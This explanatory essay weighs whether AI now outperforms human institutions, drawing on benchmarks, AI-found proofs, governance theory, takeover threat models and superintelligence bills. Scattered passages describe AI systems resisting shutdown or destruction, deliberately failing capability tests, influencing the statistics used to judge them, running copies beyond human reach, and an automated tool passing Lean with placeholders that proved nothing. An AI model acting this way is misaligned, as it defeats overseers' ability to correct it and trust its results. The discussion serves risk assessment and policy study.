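AI systems still fail at a lot of ordinary professional work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Despite this very fast progress, the best system still did worse than one professional on nearly six projects in ten. It therefore falls short of an individual threshold on this kind of work, and so of any collective one.

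OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

A company can have a model that proves the Unique Games Conjecture and still be unable to rely on its agents for an afternoon's work. One likely reason is that a famous conjecture comes with an exact statement and standard of success, while a task from a colleague often depends on things nobody has written down, such as what the team tried last month and why it gave up.

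AI also seems weak at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she reports that two scored near chance and the third scored below it.

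With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even the best result is weak evidence of any skill. TASTE also could not reveal superhuman judgement, because a machine that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

### Whether AI has surpassed a field by solving its open problems

Open problems are a biased test because the field has, by definition, solved none of them. Suppose mathematicians have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, and a machine starting with the same knowledge could solve 500, including 50 of the 100 that remain open. The machine would win 50 to 0 on the open problems but lose 900 to 500 on the full set.

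A fairer test would include problems that people have already solved, but withhold the solutions from the system. Developers could train a system only on texts from before a certain date, then test whether it can make discoveries that people made later. Genewein and colleagues imagine an extreme version, in which a model learns only from science before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

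Announcements are also selective, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. Readers can't judge a system's success rate unless they know how many problems it attempted. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025, mathematicians had tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the test, said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results.

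Selection is a weaker objection to the more recent results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody could have picked it afterwards for being easy for machines. Only a week before the result, forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035. But Anthropic reports that when it first asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, in August, Claude failed and improved a related result instead.

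The number of results matters too. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model the company began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. It may have failed at thousands of others, but mathematicians working without AI have never solved famous problems nearly that fast.

However, AI systems have beaten only the people who worked on each problem, not a whole field working only on that problem. If 100 mathematicians had worked full time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 (probably a generous guess), they would have put in 16,700 expert-years, about an eighteenth of the total for DeepMind's hypothetical group.

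### How much credit belongs to the machine

A result that people and AI produce together is evidence of what they can do as a team. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Claude's failure in August gives this some support, but Alpöge may have had a better model or more computing power by November. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge's skill and his access to better models both played a part. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, since most needed only one prompt.

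All of these systems also learned from earlier human work. The Riemann proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, and the Lean version relies on many published theorems. This does not by itself make the comparison unfair, because every mathematician learns from predecessors and DeepMind gives its hypothetical experts the textbooks of 2010.

The more serious question is whether AI can go beyond ideas that people have already had. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible "Abstraction Barrier". If it exists, systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The 2026 results count against the most pessimistic version of this idea. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the machine's proof "invents a completely new bizarre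 code". But the code is a new object within an existing theory, which is a much smaller step than inventing the idea of force from observations of falling objects.

### Why proofs are a special case

Proofs are unusually easy to check. Once mathematicians have confirmed that a theorem's statement means what it should, Lean can check the proof. In another release of AI-generated mathematics, noze notes, a reader could check the translation into Lean by reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages. Checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, after people had failed to find one for 167 years.

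Most knowledge is harder to check than a proof. A medical trial can take decades, and researchers may still disagree about what caused the result. Reliable checks also help developers train a system, because they can reward it whenever its proof passes. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including work on better AI. If he is right, success in mathematics is good evidence of ability in software and chip design, but weaker evidence of ability in education or diplomacy.

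Even in mathematics, researchers not only establish which statements are true but also explain why and teach the explanation to others. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with AI and intended to be readable by people. The guide reduces the result to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright.

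Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, and other people can study it once it is public. One reader of the blog adds that mathematicians accept the human proof classifying the finite simple groups, a basic kind of object in algebra, even though nobody understands all of it.

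The gap may also narrow quickly. Alpöge admitted that his code was full of junk, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). Within five days of the code's release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude had rewritten its 17 million lines as about 76,000. That is still far too long for most people to study, but AI may be able to help with explanation as well as proof.

The evidence suggests that AI has overtaken human mathematicians, as a field, at proving many precisely stated theorems. It doesn't show that AI has overtaken them at mathematics as a whole, because nobody has tested whether AI could choose the field's questions, develop its concepts and train its members as well as they do.

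### Which parts of the threshold AI has met

AI has met DeepMind's requirement for speed on some mathematical problems. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 28 August, and they solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). DeepMind's definition allows the machine a year, about 100 times as long. Together, the agents worked at most 880,000 hours, or 440 working years, compared with the human group's 300,000 working years.

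The evidence that AI can outperform a large group of experts on a single problem is strong but indirect. All four problems in the table date from 2002 or earlier, so mathematicians had at least eight years to work on each one using technology from 2010 or earlier. But no result so far shows how DeepMind's well-coordinated group would have done.

The definition also requires a system to outperform the group reliably. To test this, people would have to choose the problems beforehand and count every failure. OpenAI has helped by publishing statistics on how many problems it attempted, but it chose the problems itself. Its results also vary in reliability. Huxiu reports that the day after releasing 722 manuscripts in October, OpenAI withdrew three and corrected 14 because of sign errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some results without Lean versions "could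 have issues".

AI clearly does not yet meet the requirement to outperform people on virtually all tasks. Its failures on freelance projects and short research tasks are too common to count as rare exceptions, and both types of work involve skills that many other kinds of work need. None of these tests measures institutional work, such as running a hospital or settling a legal dispute.

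## When institutions can no longer judge the answers

Tests like these measure ability, but the regime reading of superintelligence is about whose answers people treat as the standard. Setting that standard involves producing an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. A machine could take over any one of these tasks while people still did the others.

### A proof, a drug and an interest rate

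Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and software confirmed it within about a day. People still have to decide whether it earns the $1 million prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomes the verified proof but expects an "arduous" journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar, and mathematicians then have at least two years to examine it. A committee considers an award only if mathematicians broadly accept the solution. But the institute controls only the prize, and mathematicians can already use the result in their own work without understanding the proof.

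In medicine, people could remain in charge of checking answers long after they had stopped producing the best ones. Suppose an AI designs a drug for heart failure using reasoning that no pharmacologist can follow. Hospitals can still test it on 2,000 patients, giving half the old treatment and half the new one. If 100 patients die on the old treatment and 70 on the new one, the drug probably works, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 60 trials. Doctors don't need to know how the drug works. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain.

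Checking becomes harder if the AI designs a different drug for each patient, since no trial can test a drug that only one person will take. Researchers could instead randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary doctors and compare the two groups. A regulator who relied on that trial would be approving the AI rather than the individual drugs.

In economic policy, the ability to check an AI's advice could be the first thing people lose. A country has only one economy, so there is no control group. If a central bank raises interest rates on an AI's advice and inflation falls from 5% to 2%, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The same is true when human central bankers make the decision, but legislators can partly make up for it by questioning them about their reasons, with help from staff economists. If the reasons came from a model that none of the economists could follow,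 legislators would lose this check but keep their vote and their formal authority.

### The discernment horizon

In his June 2026 essay *The Flat Curve Society*, the software engineer Steve Yegge uses the term "discernment horizon" for the point past which a user cannot tell whether an answer is right. He compares this to interviewing a job candidate in a field you know nothing about, where you can't tell an expert from a charlatan.

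Users can also fail to notice that a new model is better because their problems are too easy. Yegge calls this the "demand horizon", and users can get past it by trying a harder problem. He keeps a list of projects that earlier models failed at and tries them on each new one. For example, no model in Anthropic's Opus class could write the browser interface for his computer game, but Fable was doing it well. The discernment horizon is more serious because a harder problem only makes the answer harder to judge.

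Pesce (2026), in *Relative Superintelligence*, argues that a company whose staff cannot grade a model's work has good reason to buy a weaker model whose work they can grade. The ability to evaluate answers then matters as much as the ability to pay for them, and Pesce thinks a company can develop that ability only through years of experience in its field. He probably exaggerates, since companies already hire auditors and consulting engineers to judge work that their own staff can't, though this helps only while someone outside the company can still judge it.

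### Hard to find, easy to check

Yegge sums up his argument as "Superhuman means unverifiable", a slogan that Pesce repeats. As a general rule, it is false. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in under an hour. Similarly, an ordinary computer could verify a superhuman machine's answers to the factoring tests mentioned earlier.

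Yegge's game is another partial exception. He can find out whether the interface works by playing the game, without reading the code, but playing won't reveal a security hole that an attacker will find next year.

Formal proofs are the most important exception so far. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run a Lean proof through the checker, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics. People still need some expertise to know what the computer has checked. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two attempts to translate OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture into Lean. In one, an automated system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. In the other, a separate team finished the translation, but only by assuming two deep results from number theory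 without proof.

Checking that an answer works is usually easier than checking that no better answer exists or that nothing will go wrong. A school can quickly check a timetable for clashes, but proving that no shorter timetable is possible may be as hard as finding one. A one-year trial can show that a drug saves lives, but not that it is safe to take for forty years. Inspecting a sample doesn't help much when one mistake can ruin everything. If a plan has 1,000 steps and one contains a fatal error, an inspector who examines 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of seeing it.

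The discernment horizon therefore depends on the type of question and the available tools as well as the machine's capability. Park wants to extend it by requiring AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that software can check. He accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. In the interest-rate example, a proof could show that inflation will fall if households react as the model assumes, but not that they will react that way.

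### Governing without comparable understanding

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines what happens when the people meant to oversee an authority can't judge its decisions. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those who are governed. Citizens need to follow the case for a law to assess it, and they need to recognise arbitrary treatment to object to it.

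He applies six conditions to the constitutional superintelligence described earlier, which has a limited role that human institutions can revoke and must periodically renew. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems below would arise even without a hostile machine.

| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | They cannot follow the reasons, even with full access to them | Structural, needs new theory |
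| Accountability | Overseers can see what the system does, demand reasons and impose penalties | They cannot judge the reasons, and the system may get round the penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Nobody knows how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest the system's power | It could interfere with them at will, even if it never does | Structural, needs new theory |
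| Subsidiarity | The system decides only what lower levels of government cannot decide well | It does almost everything better, so its role keeps growing | Structural, open to better design |
| Resilience | Society can cope if the system fails | Everything depends on one system | Structural, open to better design |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would persist however people built the system. Better institutions might still fix two of the four failures. Several systems that check each other would reduce the dependence on any single system.

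The system's role is harder to limit because it could grow in three ways. Legislatures might vote the system new powers after seeing how well it used the old ones. The system might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Or its role might spread into areas that overlap with its own, as housing does with health policy. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: strict constitutional limits, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries.

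A European Union example shows why formal limits may not be enough. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law concerns something member states should decide for themselves. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, enough to force the European Commission to review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because member governments didn't support it. The Commission could legally have gone ahead despite the objections. Such objections might rarely succeed against a system that nearly always had the better argument.

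Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. The philosopher John Rawls held that governments must justify their power by reasons that citizens can assess. A company that keeps its software secret violates this requirement, but disclosure could fix that. If no human could follow the reasoning even after full disclosure, Rawls's theory doesn't define what would count as a justification. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, however kindly they behave. The usual remedy for such power is to reform an institution or replace its officials, but neither would remove the gap in ability between a superintelligence and humans.

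Corrigibility raises a different problem. In 458 BC, the Roman dictator Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost notes that such dictators lived in a society that could enforce its expectations and punish anyone who clung to power. A superintelligence might accept correction because it wanted to, but ensuring that it wants to is the unsolved problem of aligning AI with human values. It might also accept correction because it couldn't escape its constraints, but nobody has demonstrated constraints that would hold at that level of ability.

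### Why separate checks fail together

Rost also argues that checks which work independently today would begin to fail together. Today, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank that explains its decisions badly still has to answer to legislators, who can refuse to reappoint its head. But if the authority were far more capable than everyone who oversees it, citizens, legislators and courts would all be unable to judge its performance for themselves.

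Suppose three bodies review a harmful decision, and each has a 20% chance of missing the problem (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same problems because none of them can follow the reasoning, all three miss it 20% of the time, and adding a fourth body with the same limitation wouldn't lower that rate.

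Rost himself raises the objection that the result is built in. He takes his conditions from democratic theory, which requires decisions that people can understand, and then applies them to a system that by definition exceeds human understanding. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, since central banks largely meet the accountability condition while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could meet its conditions, however well it governed. Rost's better reply is that the conflict reveals an assumption political theorists had never needed to state.

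Rost's claim that people would be unable to follow the reasons is also open to doubt. He argues that a system limited to reasoning humans can follow would lose its advantage. But as Cole's factors show, an answer can be very hard to find and still have a short justification. A superintelligence might discover a flaw in a banking law by methods nobody understands, then describe a transaction that exploits it. Any banking lawyer could confirm that the transaction would work. Other decisions might depend on thousands of small considerations and have no short justification. Rost's argument is strongest for these decisions, and he suggests restricting a system's role to areas where people can at least judge the results.

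### Relying on track records

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, because the experts have been right before. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. On this view, citizens would only need to see that a superintelligence's advice worked. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but sees two problems. If a system changes the whole economy, it is hard to tell how things would have gone without it, and a very capable system could learn to influence the statistics people use to judge it.

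Track records are also weak evidence about rare disasters. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year makes 80 decisions in a decade. Even if each decision carried a 3.7% risk of disaster, or one disaster every three or four years on average, the bank would have a 5% chance of getting through the decade without one. A hospital that uses an AI on 100,000 patients a year can detect much rarer harms. Results are therefore a reasonable basis for trust where there are many similar cases, harm shows up quickly, and someone other than the system records what happened. Medicine often meets these conditions, but economic policy rarely does.

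Even a long record covers only the conditions in which people collected it. A system might give excellent advice through twenty years of stable prices and then fail in the first banking crisis, as a human adviser might.

### Using AI to check AI

Another solution is to have one AI check another. Pesce thinks this could work while machines surpass people only in particular fields. Once machines surpass people at everything, he argues, only a greater superintelligence could check a superintelligence, and only a still greater one could check the checker, so people would become clients who take the result on trust.

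The regress stops if the final checker is simple enough for people to inspect. Lean's core program is far less capable than the AI systems whose proofs it checks, and people can read its code. A clever AI can also make another AI's work easier to judge by pointing to a specific flaw. A doctor who could not have found a dangerous drug interaction in a 500-page treatment plan may recognise it at once when shown the two prescriptions.

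Pesce's worry is more serious for questions without a simple final check. Two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. Systems from rival companies might be more independent, but they could still share an interest in gaining more authority over people. Rost accepts that several systems with different goals could improve resilience and perhaps non-domination. They would help less with legitimacy, because citizens still could not follow the argument between them.

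### Trust that a system has not earned

Institutions can also defer to a system that isn't especially capable. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores when sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limitations. The developer had kept the method a trade secret. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each offender.

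The court did say that the scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. This distinction works only if the judge has an independent view of the case and is willing to overrule the program. A busy judge who sees "high risk" beside a defendant's name may find that difficult. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, yet secrecy and an appearance of expertise were enough to leave judges unable to check its scores.

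Pesce calls the intelligence that people imagine in a machine "projected superintelligence." In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and users credited it with understanding and empathy even though they knew it was a program. Pesce proposes teaching people what the systems actually do. That would help an individual user, but a defendant can't inspect a secret formula, however much he knows about software.

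Institutions can also lose their judgement by getting rid of the people who have it. Park reports that in 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He blames budget cuts and restructuring, along with a growing belief that universities needn't pay people to do what machines can do. To show why such people are needed, he describes researchers who trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, and then worked out that it had converted addition into rotation around a circle. They could see this only because they already knew the mathematics involved.

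The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, fears that his field will voluntarily give up understanding. He was responding to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it in full. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which only establishes that it is true.

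Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't checked. Gamburd compares this to holding a promissory note that any trained person could redeem by reading the proof. He thinks people can probably still read the Navier–Stokes proof, but he expects AI to produce others that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because training rewards proofs that pass the checker whether or not anyone can read them. Accepting such a proof would be an act of faith. He thinks the turning point will come when journals publish one and other mathematicians build on it.

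Gamburd calls the authority behind such proofs "subhuman superintelligence". He takes "subhuman" from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who used it for a lack of *humanitas*, a combination of moral values, learning and civility. A machine without *humanitas* could calculate faster than any person, but Gamburd thinks it could only issue verdicts, because it would have no reasons of its own to give.

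Gamburd goes too far when he writes of a theorem accepted this way that "Nothing in it is true, everything in it is command." Anyone can rerun the checker, so trust that the theorem is true is well earned and doesn't depend on OpenAI's authority. His complaint about understanding is stronger, although mathematicians may come to understand such proofs later. Before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to prove a related result. According to Scientific American, Lean confirmed it, but Buckmaster found the AI's explanation barely readable, and the two began rewriting it step by step. Gamburd himself reports that Buckmaster later explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour by phone.

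Gamburd also thinks mathematicians still have some power, because AI companies want them to recognise these results as mathematics. He proposes that they cooperate only with companies that respect their practices, much as Indigenous nations in North America played rival empires against one another. This could influence a company that wants a prize or a journal's approval, but it would have little effect on a trading firm that used an unreadable theorem to price options, since the firm would need only the right prices.

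## Whether the threshold is useful for risk assessment and law

The main reason to use a collective threshold in risk assessment is that if institutions can no longer judge a machine's answers, they may also fail to notice when it does harm.

People detect and resist most large threats through institutions. A doctor who sees two patients with an unusual pneumonia may think little of it, but a health agency that receives similar reports from forty hospitals can recognise an epidemic, trace its source and organise a response. Banks, police forces and armies also notice patterns that none of their staff could see alone. A well-run institution might therefore still detect and resist a machine that outperformed every individual. If the machine outperformed institutions too, people would lose that defence, and a threshold based on individuals wouldn't show when this had happened.

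In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation in December, after its staff investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. It could do this because it employed people to follow up such alerts, and it could then warn everyone else within days. An attacker able to outthink that whole network of firms and agencies might never have set off the alert.

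The same case also suggests that a collective threshold is too high. The hackers were ordinary people, yet some of the world's best-funded institutions failed to notice them for most of a year. An attacker needs to find only one gap among all the entry points the defenders have to watch.

### Danger below the threshold

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity through numbers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who can train one human-level system can soon run a huge number of copies. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run copies for a total of

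10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is about 320 million years of work, and Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million copies running for a year each. If the copies worked together against people, they would mainly need somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off, and they wouldn't need better ideas than human experts have.

This is a strong objection to individual thresholds, because no single copy would meet one. It is weaker against DeepMind's threshold, which applies to all the copies together. But the copies could still be dangerous without meeting it, since winning a conflict with governments doesn't require beating 30,000 experts at virtually every task.

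Joe Carlsmith (2022) also uses a lower threshold in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or scientific research. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

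| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
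| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. All six figures are judgements, and modest changes to them would alter the result a lot. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the product would be about 13%.

The first four steps don't depend on whether AI outperforms institutions. The comparison matters at the fifth step, when governments and companies would presumably resist, but what a system could do then would also depend heavily on its access. For example, a moderately skilled system with the passwords to a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one on an isolated computer.

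*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a route that involves no conflict. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work and a few companies pay most of the tax, that reason weakens. Citizens could still vote, but they might rely on AI for their news while officials rely on it for advice, so each loss of influence would make the others harder to reverse.

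Norway offers some evidence against the economic part of this argument. The country funds roughly a fifth of its public spending with oil money and remains a stable democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Norwegians still do nearly all the other work in their economy. Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if people were no longer needed for that work either.

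A test of ability could miss this process completely, because each AI system involved might be only slightly cheaper or better than the person it replaced. The regime reading of superintelligence fits this process much better. But a regime is easiest to recognise once it is established, and by then a warning would be of little use.

Narrow skills can do harm even earlier. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) changed a drug-design program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Making the chemicals would still be difficult and dangerous, but a software attack requires no such step. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. A machine that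 was superhuman only at writing such malware would be far from any definition of superintelligence.

The collective threshold therefore comes too late to be the first warning. It is more useful when an assessor applies it to one defence at a time. For example, a national cybersecurity agency could try to detect an AI system instructed to break into a copy of a hospital's network. If the agency missed one intrusion in three, that would be a reason to restrict the system, whatever its score in mathematics. The exercise might take a few weeks, compared with ten years for DeepMind's hypothetical experts, but it would only show how the agency performed when its staff expected an attack.

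### Watching power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that power, meaning the ability to change the environment, matters for safety rather than intelligence. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, while tools and organisation have enormously increased people's power over their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and would rather treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They think safety depends mainly on what people allow a system to do, so they favour limited permissions, monitoring and ways to stop a system that misbehaves. They also want society to become better at withstanding failures of every kind.

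Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand over power to AI slowly, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, since owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In areas where mistakes can kill, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

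The sepsis program is also evidence for the other side, because safety rules did not slow its adoption enough for hospitals to learn how well it worked first. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before independent researchers published its failure rate in 2021. These hospitals had given an AI system some influence over life-and-death decisions without knowing its accuracy, much as American courts did with COMPAS.

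A more general reply is that intelligence is one way of getting power. A system that is good at hacking can acquire permissions that nobody gave it, and people will tend to give more responsibility to a system that gives excellent advice. Competition can also weaken limits on an AI's power. If one trading firm profits from letting its AI act without approval, its rivals will find it costly to keep a person in charge of every trade. AI companies are already giving their own systems a growing share of their research, so forty years may be a poor guide to how fast the most eager users will move.

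Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an assessor needs to know more than how capable a system is. The same model poses a much smaller risk when it can only answer questions than when it can spend money, write to the public and run other programs. Their approach also works without an agreed definition of superintelligence. Its weakness is that permissions restrict a system only if people understand what it could do with them, and they can't judge that without some measure of its ability.

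### Four proposals to restrict superintelligence

A risk assessor can work with a rough threshold, but a law has to state in advance what a company must not do. Four prominent proposals from 2025 and 2026 take different approaches. The Statement on Superintelligence is the public call for a prohibition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a bill from US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted an international treaty. The newest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

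| Proposal | Whom the machine is compared with | Who decides | What would trigger restrictions before a superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | All humans | Scientists and the public, but no named body | An aim to develop superintelligence, with no measurable starting point |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Humans, without saying which | The Department of Energy | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations |
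| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Humanity as an opponent | An international technical body | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Humans, without saying which, or humanity as an opponent | A new federal department | Certain warning signs, and a pause on all advanced AI |

The Statement calls for a ban that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. These conditions cover when to lift the ban, but not how to recognise a violation. A petition doesn't need to specify that, but a legislature that wanted to act on the Statement would have to.

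The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a federal testing programme before release, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. It would not ban superintelligence. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets three conditions, or could easily be modified to meet them: it can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Whether a company must take part in testing depends on the size of the training run, not on whether its model meets this definition. Officials running the programme would use the definition to look for signs that such a system was likely to appear, and would propose what the government should do, including possible nationalisation.

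*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, uses similar words but sets a much lower threshold. A system would count as an artificial superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in "a broad range" of areas, which is less demanding than "most". It would not also have to act independently or be able to modify itself.

The word "match" makes the ban much broader. A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is closer to what DeepMind calls artificial general intelligence, and today's leading models may already qualify, even though they fail at most freelance projects. News reports describe a higher threshold. According to Roll Call, the bill would ban AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also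 describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. If the final text uses "match", it could permanently ban products that millions of people use, whereas "exceed" would still let companies build systems equal to the best humans, subject to the new department's rules.

The bill has a second definition, which would cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's draft treaty similarly defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose abilities are superhuman enough that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. These two definitions are the closest of the four proposals to a collective threshold, because a machine could destroy or disempower humanity only by overcoming the institutions that would try to stop it. They require a machine to be able to defeat institutions, but not to do every task that institutions do, so they avoid the objection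 that a machine might be dangerous without being able to write good novels.

But nobody could safely run the test. A system that succeeded would leave no one able to enforce the law, and a system that failed might have failed deliberately or because it lacked a resource it could acquire later. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but a system that really met the second definition might be able to resist.

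The bill's list of warning signs is therefore more important in practice. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Regulators can test for these in advance. However, many existing systems have them to some degree. A program that bluffs well at poker deceives humans, and a coding agent that edits its own settings modifies its functions. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the department would have to decide how much deception or self-modification is too much.

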